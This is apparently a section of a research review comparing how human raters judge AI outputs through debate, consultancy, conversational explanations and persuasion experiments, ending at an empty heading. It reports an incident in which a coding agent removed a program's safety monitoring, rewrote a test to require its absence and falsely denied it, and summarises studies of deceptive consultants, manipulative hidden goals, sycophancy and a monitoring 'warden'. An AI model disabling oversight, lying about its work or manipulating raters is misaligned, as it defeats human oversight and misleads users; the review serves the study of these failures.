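A judge who could go on asking indefinitely might eventually get an expert to reveal the whole story. Michael and colleagues wanted to know what judges could learn in a reasonable time, so they charged for each extra round. The judge's score was

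$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The team ranked the judges by average score but paid them by the hour regardless.

The best possible score is 0, for complete certainty in the right answer with no extra rounds. A judge who says 50% at the outset scores −1. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of only 1% scores about −6.6, so confident mistakes lower the score severely. An extra round lowers it far less. A judge who already gives the right answer 80% improves their score with another round if it raises that figure to about 83%.

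| Experts | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in a debate | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person in a consultancy | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 in a debate | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One copy of GPT-4 in a consultancy | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Only the judges of human debates scored better on average than they would have by answering "50%" immediately. Michael and colleagues attribute the other groups' poor scores to the penalty for extra rounds. For human consultancy, the penalty explains only part of the poor score. It was at most 0.20 for four rounds, so the average without it would still have been about −1.04.

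This score seems low for judges who were right 74% of the time. Someone who gave their chosen answer a probability of 74% every time, and was right that often, would score −0.83 before the charge. The judges scored lower because long conversations with a dishonest expert had led them to wrong answers, and they were too confident in some of those answers. In human debates, judges tended to be slightly too cautious, except when they were more than 90% sure.

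Consultancies were about one and a half times as long as debates, and time matters to someone who has to rate many outputs. The judges agreed that human consultancies were considerably harder to judge, because they could never be sure whether the consultant was lying outright or withholding something.

### A test on scientific claims

The most recent of these experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), replaced stories with claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each true statement was paired with a plausible false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research into such flights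 and then decided they were not viable.

Participants chose the statement they believed and reported how confident they were. They then saw a three-round debate or took part in a three-round consultancy, and answered again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played every expert. The researchers took account of participants' prior beliefs, as Rahman and colleagues had in an earlier study, and arranged the groups so that roughly half of the participants began with the correct general belief about the topic.

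| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Debate significantly improved accuracy, but consultancy did not. More than 40% of the consultancy group changed their minds, but they were about as likely to move away from the truth as towards it. They also became much more confident. Their final accuracy was about what they would have reached by always believing the consultant.

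The two groups also differed in whether they could ask questions. People in the debate group read a finished transcript, while those in the consultancy group appear to have questioned the consultant themselves in a live chat. Carro and colleagues describe the judge and the consultant taking turns to write, and mention that the consultancies ran on the same chat software as the experiment's group discussions.

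The people who could ask questions improved less than the people who could only read, but the readers also had an opponent who challenged every false claim. Nobody read a finished consultancy or questioned the debaters, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of asking from the effect of having an opponent. Chance may also have contributed. The readers happened to start ten points lower, which left them more room to improve, and the gap between the two groups' final accuracies is small enough to be due to chance.

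Another 105 people provided a more direct test of adding a conversation to a fixed text. They read a debate and then joined a chat with two other models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements. Their accuracy was 54% after the debate and 57% after the chat, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 71% to 76%. Similarly, when groups of people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy did not change and their confidence rose.

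#### Why consultancy did worse here

Judges in the two story experiments were right in 74% and 78% of consultancies, while participants in Carro and colleagues' science experiment did no better than chance, most likely because they had no way to check what they were told. In the story experiments, the judge knew that the quotations were genuine and could compare them with the consultant's claims. In the science experiment, Opus 4.5 could make up a supporting fact, and the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up.

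Khan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the quotations. Their model judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because experts with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges were most accurate when the experts could present quotations but no arguments. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fact-checkers did best with evidence alone.

Other differences may also matter. Khan and colleagues selected and trained their judges, while Carro and colleagues' participants were online workers who each saw a single exchange. Opus 4.5 is far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, and its lies are probably more convincing.

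### Is it fair to make the consultant wrong half the time?

In all three experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Recchia and colleagues prefer open consultancy because real assistants are right far more often. The even split may therefore make questioning a single assistant look worse than it is.

An assistant that has made an honest mistake also has no reason to hide the evidence against it. In the contract example, Ben's assistant quoted the minimum term as soon as he asked about other clauses, whereas a consultant assigned to defend the summary would have had a reason to change the subject. Failure to extract evidence was the most common error in both story experiments, but it may therefore be much rarer with an assistant that is trying to help.

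Michael and colleagues defend the even split as a worst-case test, and they regard sycophancy as an early form of the dishonesty that the test simulates.

Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive by choosing among more versions of each argument. This helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, so the judge's accuracy fell. In debate, the same kind of selection raised the judge's accuracy. Training on raters' approval also selects for persuasive answers, which suggests that such training could make assistants harder to question effectively.

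In open consultancy, however, a judge can do well by deferring. The online discussion *when does debate help a weak judge* describes a consultancy in which the model judge always agreed with the consultant, which would give an accuracy of 60.8%. In Fleming's replication, the model judge believed the right consultant on 39 of 40 questions and the wrong one on 27 of 40. Such a judge would appear excellent if paired with a consultant that is right 95% of the time.

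#### Separating the two error rates

Researchers can resolve much of this dispute by reporting how often the judge rejects wrong answers and how often the judge rejects right ones. Readers can then calculate how accurate the judge would be with a more accurate consultant.

Michael and colleagues' results allow a rough attempt. Judges rejected 60% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended. If half of the consultants were wrong, an overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges rejected about 12% of the right answers. They were therefore five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. By the earlier condition for beating the deference baseline, this is good enough as long as

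$$\frac{m}{1-m} < 5, \qquad m < 83\%,$$

where $m$ is the share of answers that the consultant gets right. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, the same judges would score about 85%, and they would do better to accept every answer. For GPT-4 as the consultant, the limit is about 77%.

Questioning clearly helped these judges when the expert was as likely to be wrong as right, but it would have lowered their accuracy with an expert that was usually right. The case of the usually correct expert matters more to a developer who wants accurate ratings today. If the developer worries that a model may have learned to mislead its raters, the other case matters more, because raters who always accepted the model's answers would miss every deception.

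The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that judges would go on rejecting answers at the same rates. Michael and colleagues' judges knew that half of the consultants were wrong, so they had reason to be suspicious. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment knew that the model was usually right, and they overcame only 37.5% of its wrong answers. The two tasks differed in many other ways, including the judges' practice and their access to genuine quotations. But if people check less carefully when they expect a model to be right, judges will catch fewer of the errors made by an assistant they trust than of those made by a consultant they suspect.

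## Trials of conversational explanations against static displays

Researchers have also compared conversation with a fixed display in cases where nobody suspects the assistant of misleading people. In the field of *explainable AI*, a person decides a case, such as a loan application, with a predictive model's advice and an explanation of it. The explanation may appear on a *dashboard*, a screen of charts and figures, or the person may ask for it in a chat. Because both formats can use the same explanations, a trial can change the format and little else.

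These trials are evidence about rating only by analogy, and the analogy is weak. Participants judge a prediction about one case rather than a long text, and the explainer is not under suspicion. It reports what influenced the model's prediction, and that report may be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. The trials mainly provide evidence on whether a chat helps people decide when to accept advice.

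### Loan applications

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Participants first decided alone, using eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, then saw the model's advice and could change their decision. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot, people without advice were right about 60% of the time.

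Five groups, each of about 61 people, received different help. One saw the advice with no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five tabs showing, for example, the facts that most influenced the prediction, or the smallest change to the application that would have reversed it. Two groups got the same explanations through a chat in which they picked questions from menus and buttons. For one of these, the chat also repeatedly referred back to the three facts the participant had relied on at first. The last group could type anything to an agent built on GPT-4, which retrieved the explanations and put them into words.

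The last two columns below cover cases in which a participant's first decision differed from the advice.

| Help with the advice | Average time | Final accuracy | Wrong at first, switched to right advice | Right at first, resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 min | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Button chat | 52 min | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Button chat about own reasons | 45 min | 64% | 52% | 26% |
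| GPT-4 agent | 62 min | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by always accepting the advice. But all four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to switch from a right answer to the model's wrong one. They did this most often with the GPT-4 agent, and significantly more often than with the dashboard. Bansal and colleagues had already found that explanations make people accept advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

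The published averages also show how poorly people told good advice from bad. With two options, a group's accuracy $a$ and its rate of agreement with the model $A$ give the share $c$ of wrong advice that it rejected:

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{A-a}{1-m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the model's accuracy. People with the GPT-4 agent agreed with the model 89% of the time, so they rejected only about 7% of its wrong advice. By the same reasoning, they rejected about 13% of its right advice. The figures were about 15% and 14% with the dashboard, and 30% and 24% without explanations. Beating the deference baseline here would have required a ratio of more than 2.3 between the two rates, and no group came close. The choice of cases may have made this unusually hard. The model was highly confident in two of its three mistakes, and people may have found the same applicants misleading.

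#### Understanding and trust

Chat brought at most slight gains in understanding and trust. People who used the button chats did not report significantly better understanding than those who used the dashboard. He and colleagues also measured understanding objectively, by comparing the facts each participant had relied on most, three per person, with the facts that mattered most to the model. The GPT-4 group's facts matched the model's significantly less well than those of the other groups given explanations. The measure is imperfect because someone who understood the model but thought it used the wrong facts would also score badly.

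On measures of trust, people with the dashboard or a button chat found the system more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. The chats scored slightly higher than the dashboard, but the difference was not significant. These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the chat led to better understanding and higher trust.

The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to a planned four-group experiment, so its results may partly reflect who took part. Participants in this group sent 1,946 messages, about three per application, and around 40% of these came from five suggested questions. Some participants asked the agent for its own opinion on whether the applicant was creditworthy. This did not test the original verdict, and the agent had no independent view to give.

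### A chat or a written guide

He and colleagues' dashboard let people choose what to open, so it was less fixed than a written critique. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing questioning with reading a critique. Its 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, from facts such as the temperature and the time of day. Everyone saw a model's prediction and charts of how each fact affected it. One group could also ask a language model about the charts, while the other had a written list of questions and answers on the topics the chat was designed to cover.

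The researchers deliberately trained the prediction model on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as more rentals in strong wind. Participants knew the model was imperfect. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and saw the true figure after each. Then, without the chat or the guide, they made predictions for new cases and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

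| | Chat | Written guide | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 (model alone) |
| Questions on how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions on where the model errs | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

None of the differences between the chat and the guide was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues think a larger sample would not change this result much, because the differences were so small. But with about 20 people per group, the differences are uncertain. The data would be compatible with a chat that raised scores on the error questions by ten percentage points or lowered them slightly. Participants made only modest use of the help, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the experiment. The researchers call the results preliminary and plan a full study.

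Chat brought no significant gain in accuracy over the alternative in either experiment. People did worse than the model in the loan experiment, but both groups did better than it in the bicycle experiment, probably because common sense was enough to notice some of its mistakes and practice with feedback revealed others. Nobody in the bicycle experiment worked without help, so it can't show whether the explanations contributed. Kruschel and colleagues have not yet reported on trust or over-reliance, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding that a fluent chat makes over-reliance worse.

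### When questions improved understanding

The most favourable result for conversation comes from an experiment in which a human expert answered participants' questions. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, showed 120 people the predictions of three image-recognition systems on five images and asked which system would be most accurate on new images. The systems gave identical answers on the five images, so participants could identify the best one only by understanding the explanations. These marked different parts of each image as important for each system. A system that recognises a dog by its face, for instance, is probably more reliable than one that relies on the grass behind it.

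Everyone first studied the explanations alone and took the test. Half then questioned what they believed was an AI system, while the other half read the material for another 15 minutes. Those who asked questions came to understand the explanations better and became better at picking the right system. Reading more improved neither their understanding nor their choices. The answers, however, came from an expert who knew the subject and had no reason to mislead anyone. An expert can also notice and correct a misunderstanding that the person didn't ask about.

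Before language models could hold such conversations, "interactive" usually meant that people could change an input and watch the prediction change. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested this with 199 people and an algorithm for university admissions. Some could adjust an applicant's grades and test scores, while others browsed a fixed set of applicants. Those who could adjust the values answered about two more of twelve questions about the algorithm correctly and took nearly five minutes longer, but their trust did not change. The researchers hid the names of some attributes so people could not answer those questions from general knowledge about admissions.

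Understanding an algorithm better doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran three experiments with 1,296 people each. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or what someone's profession was from a short biography. People who could alter the case and watch the prediction change were no more accurate than people who saw fixed explanations, and they accepted wrong predictions just as often.

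The experiment may also have reinforced some people's biases. In the reoffending task, those who could alter the case were more likely to name race and sex among the facts that had influenced them most, although race had some predictive value in that data. In an earlier pilot, some participants hardly used the controls. One understood how the tool worked but said, "I don't know what I should do."

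Cheng and colleagues asked participants about the algorithm itself, and participants could find the answers by trying different inputs. Liu and colleagues' participants also had to work out when the algorithm was wrong, which they could not tell from how it responded to a changed input. Raters also have to work out when a model is wrong. Asking it why it gave an answer may teach them a good deal about the model without teaching them anything about whether the answer is true.

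### Comparing reasons with the model

In one trial, a chat did reduce over-reliance. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, asked 153 people to predict whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. One group worked alone. A second group made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with a chart of its reasons, and then made a final decision. The third group started by stating how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. They then saw the model's figures beside their own and could discuss the differences in a chat.

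| | Fixed explanation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions by the model that people accepted | 65% | 47% |
| Right predictions by the model that people rejected | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Accuracy was significantly higher than with the fixed explanation, and over-reliance was significantly lower. Neither group differed significantly in accuracy from people who worked alone. Both groups had committed to a prediction before they saw the model's, so doing this cannot explain the difference between them.

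In about a third of the conversations, participants questioned or doubted the model's claims. Fifteen of the 48 people in the group noticed that the model favoured applicants from the United States over those from Asia. The side-by-side figures gave participants something specific to ask about, whereas people in an open chat have to find the weak point themselves. But the trial can't separate the effect of asking questions from the effects of writing down one's own reasons, seeing the disagreements, or taking seven times as long over each decision.

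The model could also give ground. If it put an attribute's contribution at $O_{AI}$ and the person put it at $O_H$, it moved to

$$\frac{(1-U)\,O_{AI}+S\,O_H}{(1-U)+S},$$

where $U$ is the model's uncertainty and $S$ the strength that the system assigned to the person's argument. Suppose the model thinks grades add 20 points to an applicant's chances and the person thinks they add nothing. With $U=0.4$ and $S=0.6$, the model moves to 10. Some participants felt that it gave in too easily, and one wondered whether it had changed its view because of his argument or merely because its designers had programmed it to. A rater's assistant that compromised in this way would pose the same problem as the model in Bowman and colleagues' study, which accepted people's mistaken corrections.

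Ma and colleagues chose only four difficult cases, on which the model was right half the time, and they warn that the benefit may not extend to accurate models. A rough calculation supports the warning. If people kept accepting and rejecting predictions at the rates in the table, deliberation would lose its advantage over the fixed explanation once the model was right more than about 86% of the time. Above about 62%, people who deliberated would already do better to accept every prediction.

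### The illusion of understanding

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*: people think they know how a zip or a bicycle works, but become much less confident when asked to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result for AI from Chromik and colleagues. After reading explanations of a model, their participants felt that they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

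A chat could strengthen this illusion. A fluent answer in the person's own words is easy to follow, and people may mistake that ease for an understanding of the system. He et al. suggest this is why their GPT-4 agent produced the most over-reliance. They did not test it directly, for example by asking people to predict the model's advice before and after a chat.

Their data fit the suggestion. Participants who felt that the explanations had helped them understand which facts mattered agreed with the model more often but were no more accurate, and they were less likely to keep a correct answer when the model's advice was wrong. People whose reasons actually resembled the model's were more accurate, but the model was better at the task than they were, so copying its reasons would have helped them even if they didn't understand those reasons. People who tend to trust machines in general also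 reported more understanding and accepted more advice, which could produce part of the pattern without any illusion of understanding.

People can also understand an algorithm better without feeling that they do. In Cheng and colleagues' trial, people who saw the algorithm's inner workings answered about one more question correctly than those who did not, but felt no surer that they understood it. The researchers suggest that the extra detail showed people how complicated the algorithm was. A rater who feels confused after a conversation may therefore have learned more than one who feels satisfied.

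Kruschel and colleagues took the chat away before testing what people had learned, and the same method would help to detect the illusion in raters. A developer could ask raters to predict, without help, how the assistant would answer a new question or where an output was most likely to be wrong.

### What people prefer

People often like interactive help more than its effect on their accuracy justifies. Liu and colleagues' participants found the adjustable explanations more useful in both tasks about defendants, but their predictions were no more accurate. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports higher trust and a stronger sense of understanding with interactive explanations than with fixed ones, but it relied on self-reported trust.

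Preferences for chat over a dashboard vary even with the same system. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) describes a chat tool for models of energy use. All three energy specialists in its trial preferred the tool to a dashboard. They completed 100% of the tasks correctly with the chat and 93% with the dashboard, but with only three people, this difference is very weak evidence about accuracy. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, then tried the tool on a model of heart disease with five people from healthcare backgrounds, who had no clear preference. These participants found the chat easier to start with, but the dashboard let them see information about one patient and about the whole model at once. All three who gave interviews wanted the two combined.

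The healthcare version also limits the effect of fluent language by showing results on the screen in a fixed format. Its language model chooses which calculation to run but never receives the result, so it cannot misstate that result, although it can still choose the wrong calculation. An assistant for raters could similarly retrieve passages from a source without paraphrasing them.

In Ma and colleagues' trial, 43 of the 48 people who deliberated thought the discussion helped them make better-informed decisions. Yet as a group they trusted the model less than people who saw only the fixed explanation, and were less satisfied than people who worked alone. A developer who chose between these interfaces by trust ratings would pick the fixed explanation, even though people who saw it accepted nearly two-thirds of the model's wrong predictions.

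## Persuasion experiments: how a dialogue can steer the rater

In persuasion experiments, researchers tell a model to change people's minds and measure how far it succeeds, whereas the assistant in the trials of explanations had no case to argue. The results bear on questioning because the assistant and the rater can influence each other in a dialogue. The assistant can lead the rater towards a verdict, but a rater who reveals an opinion can also lead a sycophantic assistant to agree with it, and then mistake the agreement for confirmation.

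### How an assistant can lead a conversation

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes *rational persuasion*, which uses reasons that the listener can see and question, from *manipulation*, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The boundary is blurred because someone can mislead by presenting only the true facts that favor one side. In a dialogue, a model can also ask questions to learn about the person and fit its arguments to the answers. It can withhold information until it can present it effectively, and influence which options the person considers.

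An assistant that defended the contract summary could do much of this to Ben without saying anything false. It could stress the notice period in clause 14. When he asked whether another clause limits the right to leave, it could reply that 30 days' notice is common in such contracts, which doesn't answer his question. If he mentioned a worry about hidden fees, it could reassure him about fees at length. It could then offer to explain the clause on data storage, so that he never returned to the minimum term. A fixed critique can also stress the wrong things, but it can't adapt to Ben's doubts or use them to suggest his next question.

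### Conversation compared with a fixed message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of the two formats. Across three experiments, almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for one side. Conversations ran for up to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

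The messages moved opinions by about 7 points. Conversations with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further (41% more), and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further (52% more). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that this contrasts sharply with recent smaller studies. Those studies may have been too small to detect a difference of three points on a 100-point scale.

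The chance to reply may explain only part of the difference in this experiment, because a nine-minute conversation usually contains far more text than a 200-word message, and people spend longer on it. A cleaner test would compare the conversation with a fixed text of the same length.

The amount of information does seem to matter. Across the eight persuasion strategies the team gave the models, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, it would take ten to twelve extra claims to account for conversation's advantage over a message, but the average conversation contained only 5.6. Information alone therefore probably can't explain the advantage, although the rate comes from comparing strategies, not from comparing conversations with messages.

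Giving models personal data, such as a participant's age, politics or reasons for an opinion, made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. This does not show whether it helps to tailor a case to doubts that someone raises during the chat, because the models without the data could also respond to what people typed.

#### More claims, more false claims

Most of the claims (81%) were rated accurate. But instructing the models to present many facts and evidence, which was the most persuasive strategy, made them less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by the newest version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Almost 30% of claims were inaccurate under the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

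The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. An assistant that nobody designed to lie could still mislead a rater if its developers had rewarded it for convincing people.

#### Newer models and shorter replies

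Later models are more persuasive than competitive debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, but the AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, the gap was 4.1 points.

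The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI match the debaters' length and speed, with replies of about 50 words after a delay of about a minute and a half. In the earlier round, without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The limits cut its effect from about 14 points to about 10. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

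A developer could limit an assistant's replies in the same way. Shorter replies would also be easier to check, but they might leave out evidence that a rater needs. The study measured changes in opinion, so it can't show whether raters would become more accurate.

### People paid to be right

The 2025 participants received a fixed fee whatever they concluded, and the statements were political opinions with no agreed right answer. A rater who is paid for accuracy has a reason to resist a bad argument and may have a source to check it against. The models in these experiments were also instructed to persuade, which most assistants for raters would not be.

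*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to a rater's. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. A follow-up experiment with partly different questions used the model DeepSeek v3.

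| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, first experiment | 70% | 70% |
| With a human persuader | 78% | 62% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Alone, follow-up | 75% | 75% |
| With DeepSeek v3 | 84% | 58% |

A reward for accuracy therefore did not stop a dialogue from misleading people. It may have reduced the effect, but there was no group without the reward for comparison. Jain and colleagues' accuracy bonus also failed to prevent over-reliance. Money can make people more careful, but Liu, Salvi and colleagues did not let participants search the web, so they had little beyond their own knowledge to check claims against.

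Participants did learn something about their persuader. Claude's success at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or roughly 14 points over the quiz, while its success with right answers barely changed. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, but human persuaders did not lose influence. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it also followed Claude less often afterwards, although some of them may have known more from the start.

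This is encouraging for raters, who often judge many outputs with the same assistant. But Claude was wrong half the time, so participants had many chances to notice. Raters get much less practice with an assistant that is wrong once in twenty answers, and a long run of good answers builds trust.

Claude also used words such as "completely" and "definitely" more often than the human persuaders did, and this partly accounted for its greater success. The analysis was exploratory, though, and the effect may come from other features of Claude's writing that accompany such words. Both experiments show that a dialogue can mislead people who want to be right, but neither included a fixed message, so they don't show that a dialogue misleads people more than a text does.

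### Judges who gave up a right answer

A change in overall accuracy can hide many changes of mind in both directions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) counted these changes for true-or-false claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. Each judge recorded a verdict and a confidence level, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and gave a final verdict. Judges could ask questions in both formats.

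| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges: accuracy after | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| Mainstream judges: changed from right to wrong | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical judges: accuracy after | 69.0% | 64.3% |

Each format had 448 sessions. Among sceptical judges, the formats did not differ significantly in final accuracy or in the pattern of changed verdicts. Judges could ask questions in both formats, so the comparison measures the value of an opponent and cannot show the effect of questioning.

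Judges in the consultancy sessions were more open to good arguments than bad ones, but bad arguments often persuaded them too. When a consultant contradicted a judge who was right, the judge kept the right answer in only 49% of 140 sessions. When a consultant with the right answer contradicted a judge who was wrong, the judge switched in 75% of 83 sessions.

The published figures imply that judges rejected 37% of the wrong answers that consultants defended and 16% of the right ones. At those rates, judges would do better than always deferring to the consultant only if the consultant was right less than about 70% of the time.

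Consultancy also left judges poorly calibrated. The average squared distance between their stated confidence and the truth was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always says 50% would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after questioning a single consultant.

### A false answer to a direct question

Even a blunt question from a rater may not expose an omission, as an incident at OpenAI shows. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an AI agent removed a program's safety monitoring while moving the program to a new set-up, then falsely told its user that it had not.

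Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that the agent made this denial in answer to a direct question. It had first announced that the work was done, without mentioning the monitor, and the user then asked whether it had removed the monitor.

This user thought of the right question, as Ben had to. The reply was false, but the question was still useful in one way: it produced a specific claim that someone could check against the code. Running the program's tests would not have been enough, because the agent had also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.

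OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, so the incident does not prove that the agent set out to deceive anyone. A single case also cannot show how often agents answer questions this way.

### When the rater leads the assistant

Raters often test an answer by objecting to it. If the assistant backs down, the rater may conclude that the answer was wrong. The model in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment accepted mistaken corrections, and many later models have done the same.

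Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how much this depends on the conversation itself. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense, and collected cases in which two models disagreed. In about half of these, the first model was right. The researchers then showed the first model the second model's answer in several ways. In some conditions, it came as a follow-up message from a user. In another, the first model saw the question with both answers and had to choose the more accurate one.

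| How the model received the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 31% | 56% |
| Follow-up message with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Follow-up message asking if it was sure and suggesting the other answer | 43% | 65% |
| Follow-up message asserting the other answer | 76% | 93% |

The figures are averages over the eight models. All except GPT-4o mini yielded more often to reasoning in a follow-up message than to the same reasoning presented side by side. The models differed greatly. Given full reasoning in a follow-up, GPT-4.1 gave up 24% of its right answers and Llama 3.3 gave up 80%.

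A flat assertion with no reasons was the most effective objection of all, and the least informative for the person making it. Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-option questions, and a rater always asserts the option it did not choose. If the model yields at the average rates in the last row, the probability that its first answer was wrong is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.93}{0.25 \times 0.93 + 0.75 \times 0.76} \approx 29\%.$$

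Before the objection, the probability that the model was wrong was 25%, and its retreat barely changes that. If the model does not yield, the probability falls to about 9%, so its resistance is much better evidence than its retreat. But at these rates, it resists only about a fifth of the time.

When a model gives in to an objection, its new answer can also look better reasoned than it is. Kim and Khashabi found that the models discarded or twisted their original reasoning to match the objection, and seldom apologised. A rater would therefore see a new argument for their own view.

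These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may back down less often. The objections came from other models and fixed templates, and real users' objections may have different effects. A developer can repeat the test on any assistant by asking it questions with known answers, then objecting to both its right and wrong answers. Comparing how often it backs down when right and when wrong would show how much weight a rater should give to its backing down.

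The two directions of influence can also reinforce each other. A misleading answer gives the rater a mistaken belief, the rater's next question reveals the belief, and a sycophantic assistant confirms it. The rater might count the two answers as separate pieces of evidence, even though the second only repeats the first.

### Ways to protect the rater

#### A second model that gives warnings

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a *warden*, a second model that reads a user's conversation with an AI as it happens and privately warns the user about possible manipulation. The warden can't block messages or see the AI's private reasoning. 120 people each made four decisions while talking to an AI: which candidate to hire, how much access to give a coding agent, which business strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the decisions the AI had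 a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee, and in the other two it tried to help. Half of the experimental conditions included a warden.

People's decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions and by a statistically insignificant 19 points in hiring. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, which suggests that a developer's trusted model need not be as capable as the model it watches.

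The warden also raised false alarms. With a helpful AI, people made the intended decision 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In hiring, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as steering.

Whether the warden improves decisions overall therefore depends on how often the assistant is manipulative. If this happens in a share $p$ of conversations and all errors are equally bad, the warden helps when

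$$35.0\,p > 8.6\,(1-p), \qquad p > 20\%.$$

If fewer than one conversation in five is manipulative, the warden causes more bad decisions than it prevents. This threshold is rough, because some of the decisions counted as bad did no harm. For instance, users who refused a coding agent access to a folder often offered it the specific files it needed. Manipulation may also do far more damage than excessive caution, which would justify using a warden even if manipulation were rarer.

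The experiment did not involve rating outputs, and a warden for raters would have a harder task. It could detect that an assistant had avoided a question about other clauses, but it would have to read the contract to detect that clause 3 contradicts the summary, and then it could write a critique instead. Participants also rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, so a mistaken warden could itself steer a rater.

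#### A new conversation

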